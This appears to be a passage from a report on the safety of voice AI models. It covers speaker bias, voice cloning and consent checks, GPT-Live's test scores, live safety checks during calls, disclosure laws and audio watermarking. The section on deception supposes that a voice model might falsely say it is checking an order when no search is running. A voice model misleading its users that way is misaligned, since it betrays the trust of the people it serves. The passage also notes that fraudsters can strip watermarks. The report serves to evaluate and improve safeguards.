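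Larger differences can appear when a model makes a judgement. He et al. had 20 male and 23 female synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. When the job was "makeup salesperson", the figures were 45% and 26%. With so few voices, the second difference could easily be due to chance, and the first is of borderline statistical significance. Some variations of the test showed little or no bias. But the words were identical within each test, so something in the voices must have changed the answers.

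### Where the bias comes from

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) found that eight speech models were about equally accurate for different groups of speakers but tended to choose stereotyped sentences about women and older people. The models made similar choices when they received a transcript instead of a recording, so most of this bias seems to come from the underlying text models.

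Other studies point to the part of the system that processes sound as a source of the bias. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) examined several versions of the speech model LLaMA-Omni. All of them leaned towards stereotypically male answers, even though the text models inside them leaned in different directions. This suggests that the speech component they share, Whisper, was responsible. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), LLaMA-Omni's answers changed with the speaker's sex and accent, while those of another model, Qwen2-Audio, hardly changed. The source of the bias therefore seems to depend on the model's design, so a fix for one model may not work for another.

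A model can also seem fair because it makes little use of the voice. When Ambilduke and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni recordings of older speakers, it chose the stereotyped sentence 53.1% of the time, close to an even split. When they also told it in writing that the speaker was elderly, it did so 85.3% of the time. The model could recognise an elderly voice when asked, but usually didn't use that information when choosing a sentence. If developers train later models to respond more to the speaker's voice, as many want to, they could bring out stereotypes that current tests barely detect.

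He and colleagues argue that developers should give a model only the information its task requires, a rule known in computer security as the principle of least privilege. A service that books restaurant tables could pass a transcript to the language model and withhold the voice. The model then couldn't identify the caller by voice or judge their tone, though mistakes in the transcript could still put people with some accents at a disadvantage. In *AHELM*, a system that combined a transcription model with GPT-4o ranked sixth of 17 overall, so the loss of quality may be modest for many tasks. But a language tutor that corrects pronunciation couldn't work from a transcript.

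### What a developer's own tests can show

Outsiders rarely have access to a model before its safety training, so only the developer can easily measure what that training changed. GPT-4o's scores before and after the training are good evidence that OpenAI's measures worked on the cases it tested, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI created most of the spoken test questions by converting text into synthetic speech. It acknowledged that such speech may not represent background noise, people talking over each other or varied intonation. Average scores also don't show how the model responds to someone trying to get round its refusals.

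OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) improves on part of this by using real recordings from users who agreed to share them. But those tests cover harmful content and emotional reliance, not the problems described here. Red teamers examined impersonation, speaker identification and sensitive traits, but OpenAI published no scores for these. It reports only that the model already followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the two cards whether GPT-Live is better or worse than GPT-4o at refusing to name a speaker, or whether it serves different accents equally well.

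### From preset to custom voices

Preventing copied voices was simplest when OpenAI allowed developers to use only a few voices. It has since let some developers add their own. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, along with models that reproduced the original speaker more faithfully. OpenAI still restricted custom voices to customers it considered eligible.

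OpenAI currently requires an eligible customer to upload two recordings of the same person, according to its developer documentation. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to the use of their voice. The other is a 10- to 60-second sample for the model to copy. GPT-Live-1 can then hold live conversations in that voice, so a single product now offers both voice cloning and full-duplex conversation.

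With preset voices, a classifier only had to check whether the output matched an approved voice. It could do the same for a custom voice, but a match wouldn't prove that the voice's owner had agreed to its use. Establishing consent depends on the consent recording and on how carefully OpenAI vets its customers. Comparing the consent recording with the voice sample makes it harder to submit one person's consent with another person's voice. But the consent sentence is the same for everyone, so a convincing fake of the right voice might also pass. OpenAI gives no error rate for the comparison.

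Developers can also create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". All of OpenAI's API customers can use this option, and it needs no consent recording because it doesn't copy a recorded voice. The rules forbid impersonation and children's voices, and require developers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. A description is a poor way to copy a particular private person, but a scammer posing as an invented bank clerk only needs a plausible voice. Consent rules offer no protection against that kind of fraud, so OpenAI has to rely on detecting misuse and closing accounts. The audio watermarks that OpenAI added to GPT-Live in July 2026 may help to trace some of this fraud.

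Other companies sell similar tools. For example, xAI lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds and use it in real-time conversations. Someone who wants to impersonate a particular person needs only one provider with weak checks, so strict rules at OpenAI do more to protect its own service than the public.

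## Tests for harmful content, dependence and deception in spoken replies

A voice model that never copies anyone's voice can still explain how to commit a crime, encourage a lonely user to depend on it, or claim to have done something it hasn't. Developers already had written prompts to test chatbots for these failures, so the simplest way to test a speech-to-speech model was to convert those prompts to speech, as OpenAI did in 2024. By 2026 OpenAI had added recordings of real users, and its model scored worse on emotional reliance with these than with synthetic speech.

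### Reading the old tests aloud

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken replies in four steps:

1. Take a written prompt from an existing test.
2. Have a speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, read it aloud.
3. Play the audio to GPT-4o and record its spoken reply.
4. Score the words of the reply.

OpenAI judged the sound itself only where it had to, as in the tests for copied voices. The method let it reuse years of work on text and compare the two formats directly. GPT-4o's replies were safe in 95% of text cases and 93% of audio cases, and it avoided refusing harmless requests about equally well in both formats. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's text safety training mostly carried over to speech.

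That conclusion is reasonable, though 93% means 7 unsafe replies in 100, compared with 5 in 100 for text. If the two formats had used separate sets of prompts, it would take about 1,100 prompts per format to show that a difference of this size was not due to chance.

The larger problem is that synthesised speech and transcripts leave out signs of the speaker's condition. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT at two in the morning, "I'm fine, I just want to sleep," slurring her words. A model that can hear the slurring should ask whether she has taken anything. A synthesiser would read the same sentence in a clear, steady voice, so the test wouldn't show how the model responds to slurred speech.

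A transcript of a spoken reply can be misleading because it leaves out tone. "You don't have to go yet" could be a polite offer or a plea, but both would get the same score in a test that uses only the transcript. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript also omits sound effects and background noises that the model produces.

Timing matters more now that models can speak while the user is talking. If someone describes a plan to hurt a colleague and the model murmurs "mhmm" and "yeah" throughout, they may take this as approval, even if the model then refuses to help. A model can also pressure a user by repeating a question after every silence, even if each question looks harmless on its own. Noise and interruptions may make the model miss the word that makes a request dangerous or innocent. A model that refuses a harmful spoken request may also comply with the same request when someone alters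 the audio.

OpenAI treated some content more strictly in speech than in writing. It blocked GPT-4o's reply if a transcript of the user's words contained erotic or violent language, reasoning that such language can affect people more when they hear it. Because this filter worked from a transcript, it could not detect a threatening tone in otherwise ordinary words. OpenAI also filtered out music to protect copyright, and told the model not to sing at all during the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode.

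### Real and synthetic prompts for GPT-Live

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of tests based on how people use voice. The first set uses real conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI checked the users' permissions, removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and assessed whether it was safe. For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, including rare and borderline cases, and converted them into speech.

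OpenAI made both sets deliberately hard. It built the real set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal responses, and the synthetic set around areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. The scores therefore don't estimate how often GPT-Live gives unacceptable responses in ordinary use. The table shows the scores for the model that paying users received in July 2026. A score of 1.00 would mean that every response was acceptable.

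| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
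| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | no result | no result | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | no result | no result | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The clearest improvement is in illicit behaviour, where unacceptable responses to real prompts fell from 26 in 100 to 3. For GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, they fell from 40 in 100 to 6.

However, the choice of prompts favours the new model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 40 failures in common. They are equally safe, but if a tester uses only the 100 prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 in two categories, but part of the improvement could come from the same effect. GPT-Live-1's own scores are therefore more informative than its lead over its predecessor. For example, 97% on hard prompts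 about illicit behaviour is a good result regardless of the older model's score.

OpenAI ran these tests with the stronger background model connected, as it is in ChatGPT. This makes them realistic, but the scores apply to the two models together. A developer who pairs GPT-Live's voice with another company's model can't assume the scores will be the same.

### Why the emotional reliance scores disagree

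GPT-Live-1 scored higher than Advanced Voice Mode on synthetic prompts about emotional reliance (0.91, up from 0.72) but lower on real ones (0.82, down from 0.88). OpenAI says the fall is not statistically significant. A 6-point difference would normally be significant with about 270 prompts per model, so the set of real prompts was probably smaller than that. With 200 prompts per model, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, and the results would be compatible with anything from a 13-point decline to a 1-point improvement.

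Chance could therefore explain the fall, but not why the large gain on synthetic prompts failed to appear on real ones. The mini model also improved only on synthetic prompts, rising from 0.72 to 0.89, while it stayed at 0.78 on real ones. In the mental health category, GPT-Live-1 gained 27 points on synthetic prompts and none on real ones.

OpenAI says this is because the two sets test different things. The synthetic prompts contain clear, deliberately inserted risks. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, some users keep trying to steer the model towards an unsafe response, and the failures can be subtler and less severe.

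This fits emotional reliance particularly well. A prompt that OpenAI generates from its policy might be "I've stopped seeing my friends because you're all I need." A model trained on the same policy should recognise the problem at once. A real user is more likely to chat about work for twenty minutes, mention that nobody else has called this week, and say "Goodnight, love you." No single sentence requires a warning, and a warm answer may be kind or may make the user more dependent. Requests for help with a crime are usually easier to identify from one sentence, which may be why GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on both kinds of prompt about illicit behaviour.

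GPT-Live's more natural manner may also have made it worse at keeping a suitable distance from users. The scores can't confirm this, because the models differ in many ways. The scores also measure how the model responds, whereas the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT measured what happened to the users.

Long conversations make realistic testing harder. Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, described talking to the new version for 30 to 40 minutes at a time on walks (Quartz, 2026). In conversations that long, a model may respond well to each remark and still become the person's main source of company. To detect this, a test would have to score whole conversations, preferably over several weeks.

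OpenAI had already worked on this problem in text. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The GPT-Live results suggest that such gains do not automatically extend to every kind of spoken conversation.

To estimate the harm in ordinary use, OpenAI would also need to know how often these situations arise:

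*unacceptable responses = conversations × share that raise the problem × failure rate in those conversations*

If 1 in 1,000 of 100 million weekly conversations involved emotional reliance, and the model responded badly in 5% of those, it would give 5,000 bad responses a week. The 18% failure rate from the hard test would give 18,000, but that test used unusually difficult cases. OpenAI explains in its card for GPT-5.1, a later text model, that hard tests approximate the worst case, while measurements of live use show how common a problem is. OpenAI promised to monitor emotional reliance on GPT-Live after its release, but the July card contains no such measurements.

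### Checking a reply while the model is speaking

No model responds safely every time, so OpenAI also runs automated checks during the conversation. These can do the following, according to OpenAI:

1. The system checks what the user says and what the model is saying as the conversation unfolds.
2. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the model towards a safer response or interrupt it.
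3. It can play a spoken safety message.
4. It can show support resources as text, such as details of a crisis helpline if the conversation involves self-harm.
5. In higher-risk cases, it can end the voice conversation.

The system doesn't have to use these responses in order. Separate monitors can end a call about biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI can limit the service for people who repeatedly abuse it. OpenAI also lets parents turn off voice for their teenagers, and may notify a parent with a linked account if there are signs of possible self-harm.

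Such checks conflict with fast replies. A chatbot can hold back a written answer until a checker has read all of it, and the user merely waits a little longer. A voice model with human timing has to start speaking before anybody, including the model, knows exactly how the sentence will end. If it produces speech at the speed at which the user hears it, the exposure is roughly:

*words heard before the system stops = words per second × (seconds needed to detect the problem and stop − seconds of speech held back)*

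If the model speaks at 160 words a minute and the system needs 2.5 seconds to recognise a problem and cut the audio, the user hears about seven words before it stops. Holding back one second of speech would reduce this to four words, but would raise GPT-Live's typical delay on a phone from 1.1 seconds to 2.1. Holding back all 2.5 seconds would prevent the user from hearing any of them, but would raise the delay to 3.6 seconds, well within the range of delays in the original voice mode.

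A system that generates speech faster than it plays it can check what it is about to say without adding any delay. This is easy for a cascaded system, which has the text of each sentence before speaking it. A full-duplex model is harder to check because it must be ready to change course whenever the user speaks, so it can't generate as far ahead.

How much harm seven words can do depends on the subject. The first seven words of a recipe for explosives are of little use to anyone, so stopping the reply at that point prevents almost all the harm. But a cruel remark of that length may immediately harm someone who is thinking about suicide.

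A faster checker would have less of the reply to judge and would make more mistakes. If a novelist asks for help with a plot, the model might begin, "The easiest way to kill him off is in chapter nine." The first six words sound like advice on murder. It therefore makes sense to use gentle measures when the evidence is weak and to end the call only when it is strong. Briefly steering the novelist's conversation does little harm, but hanging up would be a clear overreaction. Mistakenly hanging up on a person in distress could be worse, because the call would end just when they had asked for help.

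Passing work to a stronger model removes part of the conflict. When GPT-Live says "let me look that up", the background model has time to write an answer, and its safeguards apply before the user hears it. Detailed technical instructions, which are the most dangerous material in areas such as biology, are likely to go through the background model. Flattering or possessive remarks need no research and come directly from the voice model, so the delay does not protect users from remarks that encourage dependence.

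Users also need a screen to see text resources, so these can help someone using ChatGPT on a phone but not someone who has called a company's GPT-Live agent from a landline. For that caller, it would be safer for the agent to say a helpline number aloud and repeat it slowly enough to write down.

OpenAI's July card doesn't report how quickly these safeguards act, how many unsafe replies they miss or how many harmless conversations they interrupt. OpenAI did publish precision and recall for GPT-4o's copied-voice detector. Publishing both for each kind of intervention would show whether the checks work. Publishing how many seconds of unsafe speech users hear would show how much the speed of conversation reduces safety.

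### Scams, manipulation and false claims

The scored tests cover harmful requests and some kinds of emotional harm, but not deception, for which OpenAI relied on red teaming. Internal and external testers tried scams and manipulation on GPT-Live in several languages, along with child-like voices and distorted audio. They began with a version that had no safety training and ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved.

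The testers worked without the live checks, so they could see how the model itself behaved. Early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust. It gives no number for scams or manipulation, so outsiders can't compare GPT-Live with its predecessor or successors in those two areas.

Deception can mean that a user asks the model to help deceive somebody else, for instance by playing a bank clerk, or that the model misleads the user. The second problem is more interesting in full-duplex systems, because they talk while another model works. A system may fill a pause with "I'm checking your order now," which is true only if a search is running, and the caller has no way to tell whether one is.

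Developers can test this by breaking the tool on purpose and counting how often the model reports that something has gone wrong. OpenAI did this with broken tools and missing images when it assessed GPT-5, a text model, in August 2025. A voice version of the test would also have to examine what the model says before the result arrives. A score based only on the final answer would miss a model that talked for twenty seconds as if it were reading the page, then ended with an honest "I couldn't find it."

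Backchannels need a similar test. A caller who reads out a long account number and hears "mhmm" after each group of digits will assume that the system has understood them. A tester could make some digits inaudible and count how often the model still says "mhmm", and how often it then asks the caller to repeat the missing digits.

OpenAI replaced the July model with GPT-Live-1.1 for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and released the new version to outside developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The new model recognises speech more accurately, handles letters and numbers better, and keeps a more consistent voice and accent when it changes language. OpenAI's safety report site, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate system card for it. The July scores apply only to the earlier model.

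Developers can also now put either model on standby after 5 to 60 seconds of silence, which cuts the price from 5 cents a minute to 2. The line stays open, and the model resumes when somebody speaks. This is useful when a customer goes to find a receipt, but it also makes it cheaper for a companion app to stay connected all evening. Three silent hours would cost $3.60 instead of $9. A test for emotional reliance built from separate prompts can't show how people respond to a voice that is always present.

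### How persuasion left the list of tracked risks

OpenAI once assessed persuasion separately from deception because a system can change someone's mind without lying. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its models. In 2024, persuasion was one of the framework's risk categories, and OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category with its safeguards in place.

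OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, because of its text results, and low for cybersecurity and biological threats. OpenAI (2025) still tracked persuasion as a category when it assessed GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI removed the category when it revised the framework that April.

OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit the framework's new criteria, which covered only severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a developer could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules of behaviour for models, which forbid manipulating political views, and through investigators who look for influence campaigns that use its products. It also argued that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of content.

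Critics responded quickly. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told *Fortune* it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether revenue had influenced the decision. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, said persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children, even if it was not catastrophic for everyone.

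OpenAI's argument is a better reason to leave persuasion out of its framework than to stop testing for it. Its voice experiment found almost no effect after a week, which doesn't look like a sudden catastrophe. A category designed for weapons may be the wrong place for a risk that accumulates over millions of small conversations. But a company can stop treating persuasion as a reason to block a release and still measure it. OpenAI could easily afford to repeat its 2024 voice experiment, which would show how much closer its voices have come to being as persuasive as humans.

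For GPT-Live, OpenAI considered biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It decided that the voice models could not plausibly reach the "high" level in any of these categories without help from a stronger model. That is easy to believe, because GPT-Live cannot run code by itself and is less capable than GPT-5.5, the model that did its background work at launch. For the same reasons, OpenAI didn't run the self-improvement tests. A voice adds least to these three dangers and might add most to persuasion, which the card does not score.

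### What different developers publish

Kyutai's 2024 paper on Moshi has one of the few safety sections on a full-duplex model from another developer. The team tested whether Moshi's replies were toxic but scored only their text, noting that irony and tone make speech harder to assess. It also checked whether Moshi kept its own voice in conversations with a second synthetic speaker. In 98.7% of the samples, Moshi sounded more like its own earlier speech than like the other speaker.

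The table compares what OpenAI and Kyutai reported. "Red teaming" means that testers looked for the problem but the developer published no score.

| Possible harm | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, July 2026 | Moshi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Scored, with synthetic speech | Scored, with real and synthetic speech | Scored, from text |
| Copying another voice | Scored | Red teaming | Scored |
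| Naming a speaker | Scored | Red teaming | Not reported |
| Guessing sensitive traits | Scored | Red teaming | Not reported |
| Worse answers for some accents | Scored | Not reported | Not reported |
| Emotional reliance | Discussed | Scored | Not reported |
| Persuasion | Scored | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI therefore publishes better evidence on harmful content and emotional reliance than it did in 2024, but less evidence on most harms that involve the speaker's or the model's voice. Moshi's shorter list of tests is understandable for a research model from a small laboratory, but anyone who builds a product on it would need to run the missing tests.

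Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5, which accepts spoken input, reported changes in safety for text, different languages and images, but gave no separate figure for speech. A developer of a cascaded system can more easily justify relying on text results, because the system's language model handles only text. The finished product still needs testing, because a transcription error can turn a safe request into a dangerous one, and the speech model can read a careful answer about an overdose in a cheerful voice.

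## Disclosure, audio watermarks and the law

A developer's safety tests mainly protect people who choose to use its product, but a receptionist who answers a call from it hasn't made that choice and may not know the caller is a machine. This became a public issue in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, an extension of its Assistant that phoned businesses to book tables and haircuts. Duplex said "um" and paused like a person, and the people who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to software. Fortune (2018) reported that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying". Google responded that it was designing the feature with disclosure built in.

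Google didn't explain how Duplex would identify itself, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. In a promotional video, Duplex introduced itself as the Google Assistant and described the call as automated. But in early real calls it said only that it was calling "from Google" and that the call might be recorded, according to Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*. A restaurant worker could easily think the caller was a Google employee, and human operators did handle some of the calls.

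### What the EU requires

The European Union has since made disclosure compulsory. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, providers must design any system that talks directly to people so that users learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but did not change this date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

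Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI system on a telephone call should open with a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions, an inaudible watermark or a vague reference to an "assistant". An opening such as "calling from Google" would therefore fail. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, and any system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

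One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with children, financial or health advice, and companions that users may become attached to.

Providers don't have to tell people they are talking to an AI when that is already obvious. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where an average listener would have almost no doubt, and it lists a human-sounding voice as one factor that makes this less obvious. A provider can't rely on the exception if the general public, including children and elderly people, can use the system. Providers will find it harder to avoid the duty as these voices become more human.

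The disclosure duty applies to the company that offers the system under its own name, including a company outside the EU if people in the EU hear the output. A restaurant that buys a finished booking agent is normally only a "deployer", so the supplier must build in the announcement. Police may use undercover AI agents if the law authorises it, but an AI hotline for reporting crimes must disclose that it is AI.

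A recorded message can't respond to anyone, so Article 50(1) doesn't cover it. Article 50(4) may, because it requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, including audio. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a cloned politician and an invented bank clerk with a realistic voice could both count. Private, non-professional use is exempt. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, audio needs a spoken disclaimer, with reminders in longer recordings, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

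Breaking these rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 60,000 euros. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Fines do little to deter fraudsters who can't be found. A fraudster could even obey the disclosure rule by saying, "Hello, I'm your bank's AI assistant," which will sound less suspicious as more banks use AI agents. Listeners who know they are hearing an AI still have to work out whom it represents.

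### What US law requires

American federal law deals mainly with consent. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use them need the prior express consent of the person they call (FCC, 2024). For telemarketing, that consent must be in writing (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024), though there are exemptions, such as for emergencies.

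The ruling covers live conversation as well as recordings. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* reports that the FCC considers AI-generated voices artificial because "a person is not speaking them". The FCC also refused to exempt technology that imitates a live person. But the Act applies to the party that places the call, so it doesn't protect someone who phones a company and reaches an AI agent, or who opens ChatGPT.

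People who receive unlawful calls can sue for 500 dollars per call, or up to 1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. At OpenAI's prices, the voice layer for a thousand ten-minute conversations costs 500 dollars, so a company that made those calls without consent would risk a thousand times what it paid for the voice. That risk strongly deters businesses with American assets but does little to deter gangs abroad. The rules are looser for political campaigns, which can make up to three artificial-voice calls to a landline in 30 days without consent but need consent to call mobile phones.

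The ruling may also not hold up in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this Act, so a judge could decide that a conversational AI is not an "artificial voice".

Existing rules require an artificial-voice message to identify the business or person responsible for it, but not to mention AI. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed requiring a mention of AI as well. No final rule seems to have followed by December 2026.

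Several states have filled parts of the gap. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. That law doesn't cover ordinary phone calls, but since January 2025 California has also required certain recorded calls to disclose an AI-generated voice. Utah requires a business's AI to identify itself when a customer clearly asks. In some licensed professions, the AI must also identify itself aloud at the start of a high-risk conversation.

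New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a spoken or written notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the companion was human, and reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Both laws require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California exempts simple smart speakers that don't maintain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker with a full-duplex companion would probably lose that exemption.

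| Rule | Who must comply | Live AI conversation | Recorded message | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(1), disclosure | Provider | Yes | No | In force since August 2026 |
| EU Article 50(4), deepfakes | Professional user | Can apply | Yes | In force since August 2026 |
| EU Article 50(2), machine-readable marks | Provider | Possible exemption | Yes | In force; extra time for older systems ended on 2 December |
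| FCC ruling, consent | Caller | Yes, if the AI places the call | Yes | In force since 2024 |
| FCC proposal, disclosure | Caller | Would apply | Would apply | Apparently still a proposal |
| California bot law | User of the bot | Online only | Online only | In force since 2019 |
| California robocall law | Caller | No | Yes | In force since 2025 |
| New York and California companion laws | Operator | Companions only | No | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |

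### What disclosure changes

Most of these laws assume that people will respond differently once they know they are dealing with AI. For written arguments, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of that assumption. In the study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and the rest had no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

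Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, at first seem to have found the opposite. They asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about, then imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to contact them. The contact would come from either a human or an AI chatbot and aim either to inform or to persuade. Participants then rated the idea on seven-point scales. The table shows how the ratings for AI differed from those for a human.

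| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

People judged AI outreach more harshly on every measure except their own willingness to take part. An openly persuasive purpose also lowered ratings, and it increased the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, far more than the use of AI did. Human canvassers who admit they want to change someone's mind therefore meet some of the same resistance.

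The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether reading an argument changed people's minds, while participants in the other experiment didn't read one. A voter can think less of a party for using a chatbot and still find the chatbot's figures on hospital waiting times convincing. Disclosure may therefore reduce goodwill towards a campaign without protecting voters from its arguments. If so, it will discourage organisations much more if they care about their reputation.

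The clearest tests of *spoken* disclosure are the two Chinese studies of AI callers described earlier, which measured people's cooperation rather than their opinions. Disclosure at the start of the call cut truck drivers' responses by about 11% and loan renewals by about 80%, though later disclosure reduced renewals less. Both results fit the idea that disclosure affects whether people deal with the caller at all. If the people who stay on the line are as easy to persuade as before, losing 11% of listeners reduces a campaign's total influence by 11%.

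These results are harder to reconcile with the finding that AI did not affect willingness to take part in political outreach. The US estimate is precise enough to make a fall in willingness of more than 0.2 points unlikely. But it is easier to say in a survey that one would talk to a chatbot than to do so when the phone rings, and the loan customers had money at stake. Some people may also prefer a machine. In the UK, people who usually avoided political conversations responded more favourably to AI outreach than others did, perhaps because arguing with software is less awkward.

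Listeners may also forget a disclosure once the conversation sounds human. In the truck-driver experiment, "oh" and "um" improved the chatbot's results even after it had said it was a chatbot. The same may have been true of Duplex. Scientific American reported that a version that properly identified itself still used humanlike hesitations. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a disclosure changes how much a full-duplex system's spoken arguments affect listeners' opinions.

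### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a pattern in a sound that people can't hear but software can find. Digital speech consists of samples, often 16,000 a second. In the textbook method, a program adds a tiny amount to some samples and subtracts it from others, in an order that looks random but depends on a secret key. A detector with the key multiplies each sample by +1 or −1 in the same order and adds up the results. With unmarked speech, the products mostly cancel out. With marked speech, the tiny amounts all push the total the same way. The number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds what chance would produce is roughly:

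*detection score = (watermark strength ÷ speech strength) × √(number of samples)*

Suppose the watermark is 1% as strong as the speech. One second of sound gives a score of about 1.3, which unmarked speech would reach one time in ten. Ten seconds give a score of 4, which unmarked speech would reach about one time in 30,000.

Watermarks are harder to detect over the telephone. Traditional phone lines carry only 8,000 samples a second, so reaching a score of 4 takes 20 seconds of speech. If compression also halves the watermark's strength relative to the speech, it takes 80 seconds. Some loss is hard to avoid, because compression discards details that listeners won't miss, and an inaudible watermark is one of them. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo and noise and disturbs the timing that the detector relies on.

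OpenAI began adding a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, both in ChatGPT and for outside developers. According to Google, which created SynthID, the audio version converts the sound into a spectrogram (an image of its frequencies over time), adds the mark there and converts the result back into sound. Google says it designed the mark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Neither company seems to have published detection rates for phone calls or re-recordings of GPT-Live.

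In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine other openly available watermarking schemes against 22 types of attack, including signal processing, physical distortions and alteration by AI. No scheme survived all of them. The attacks included deliberate attempts at removal, so a determined fraudster could probably remove a watermark, but an ordinary phone call wouldn't necessarily erase every one.

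### Why a watermark doesn't help during a call

OpenAI offers a public tool that detects its watermarks in supported audio files. Suppose a woman phones a man, says she is from his bank's fraud team and tells him to move his savings at once. To use the tool, he would have to record the call, save it in a supported format and upload it while she urged him to hurry.

The result also wouldn't tell him much about whether the call was really from his bank. A watermark would show that the voice came from an OpenAI product, but his bank might use one too. If no watermark were found, the caller could be human or could be using another company's model or an openly available one, or the phone line could have destroyed the watermark.

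Checking the audio afterwards is more useful for voicemails and recorded messages, where nobody has to decide within seconds. It could help an election office show that a candidate never said something, or help investigators find out which company's system produced a voice.

EU law also treats detection mainly as something people do when they become suspicious. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio and provide a means of detection. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The detection result must be available when someone is first exposed to the content, but the Commission interprets this as the moment the person decides to check.

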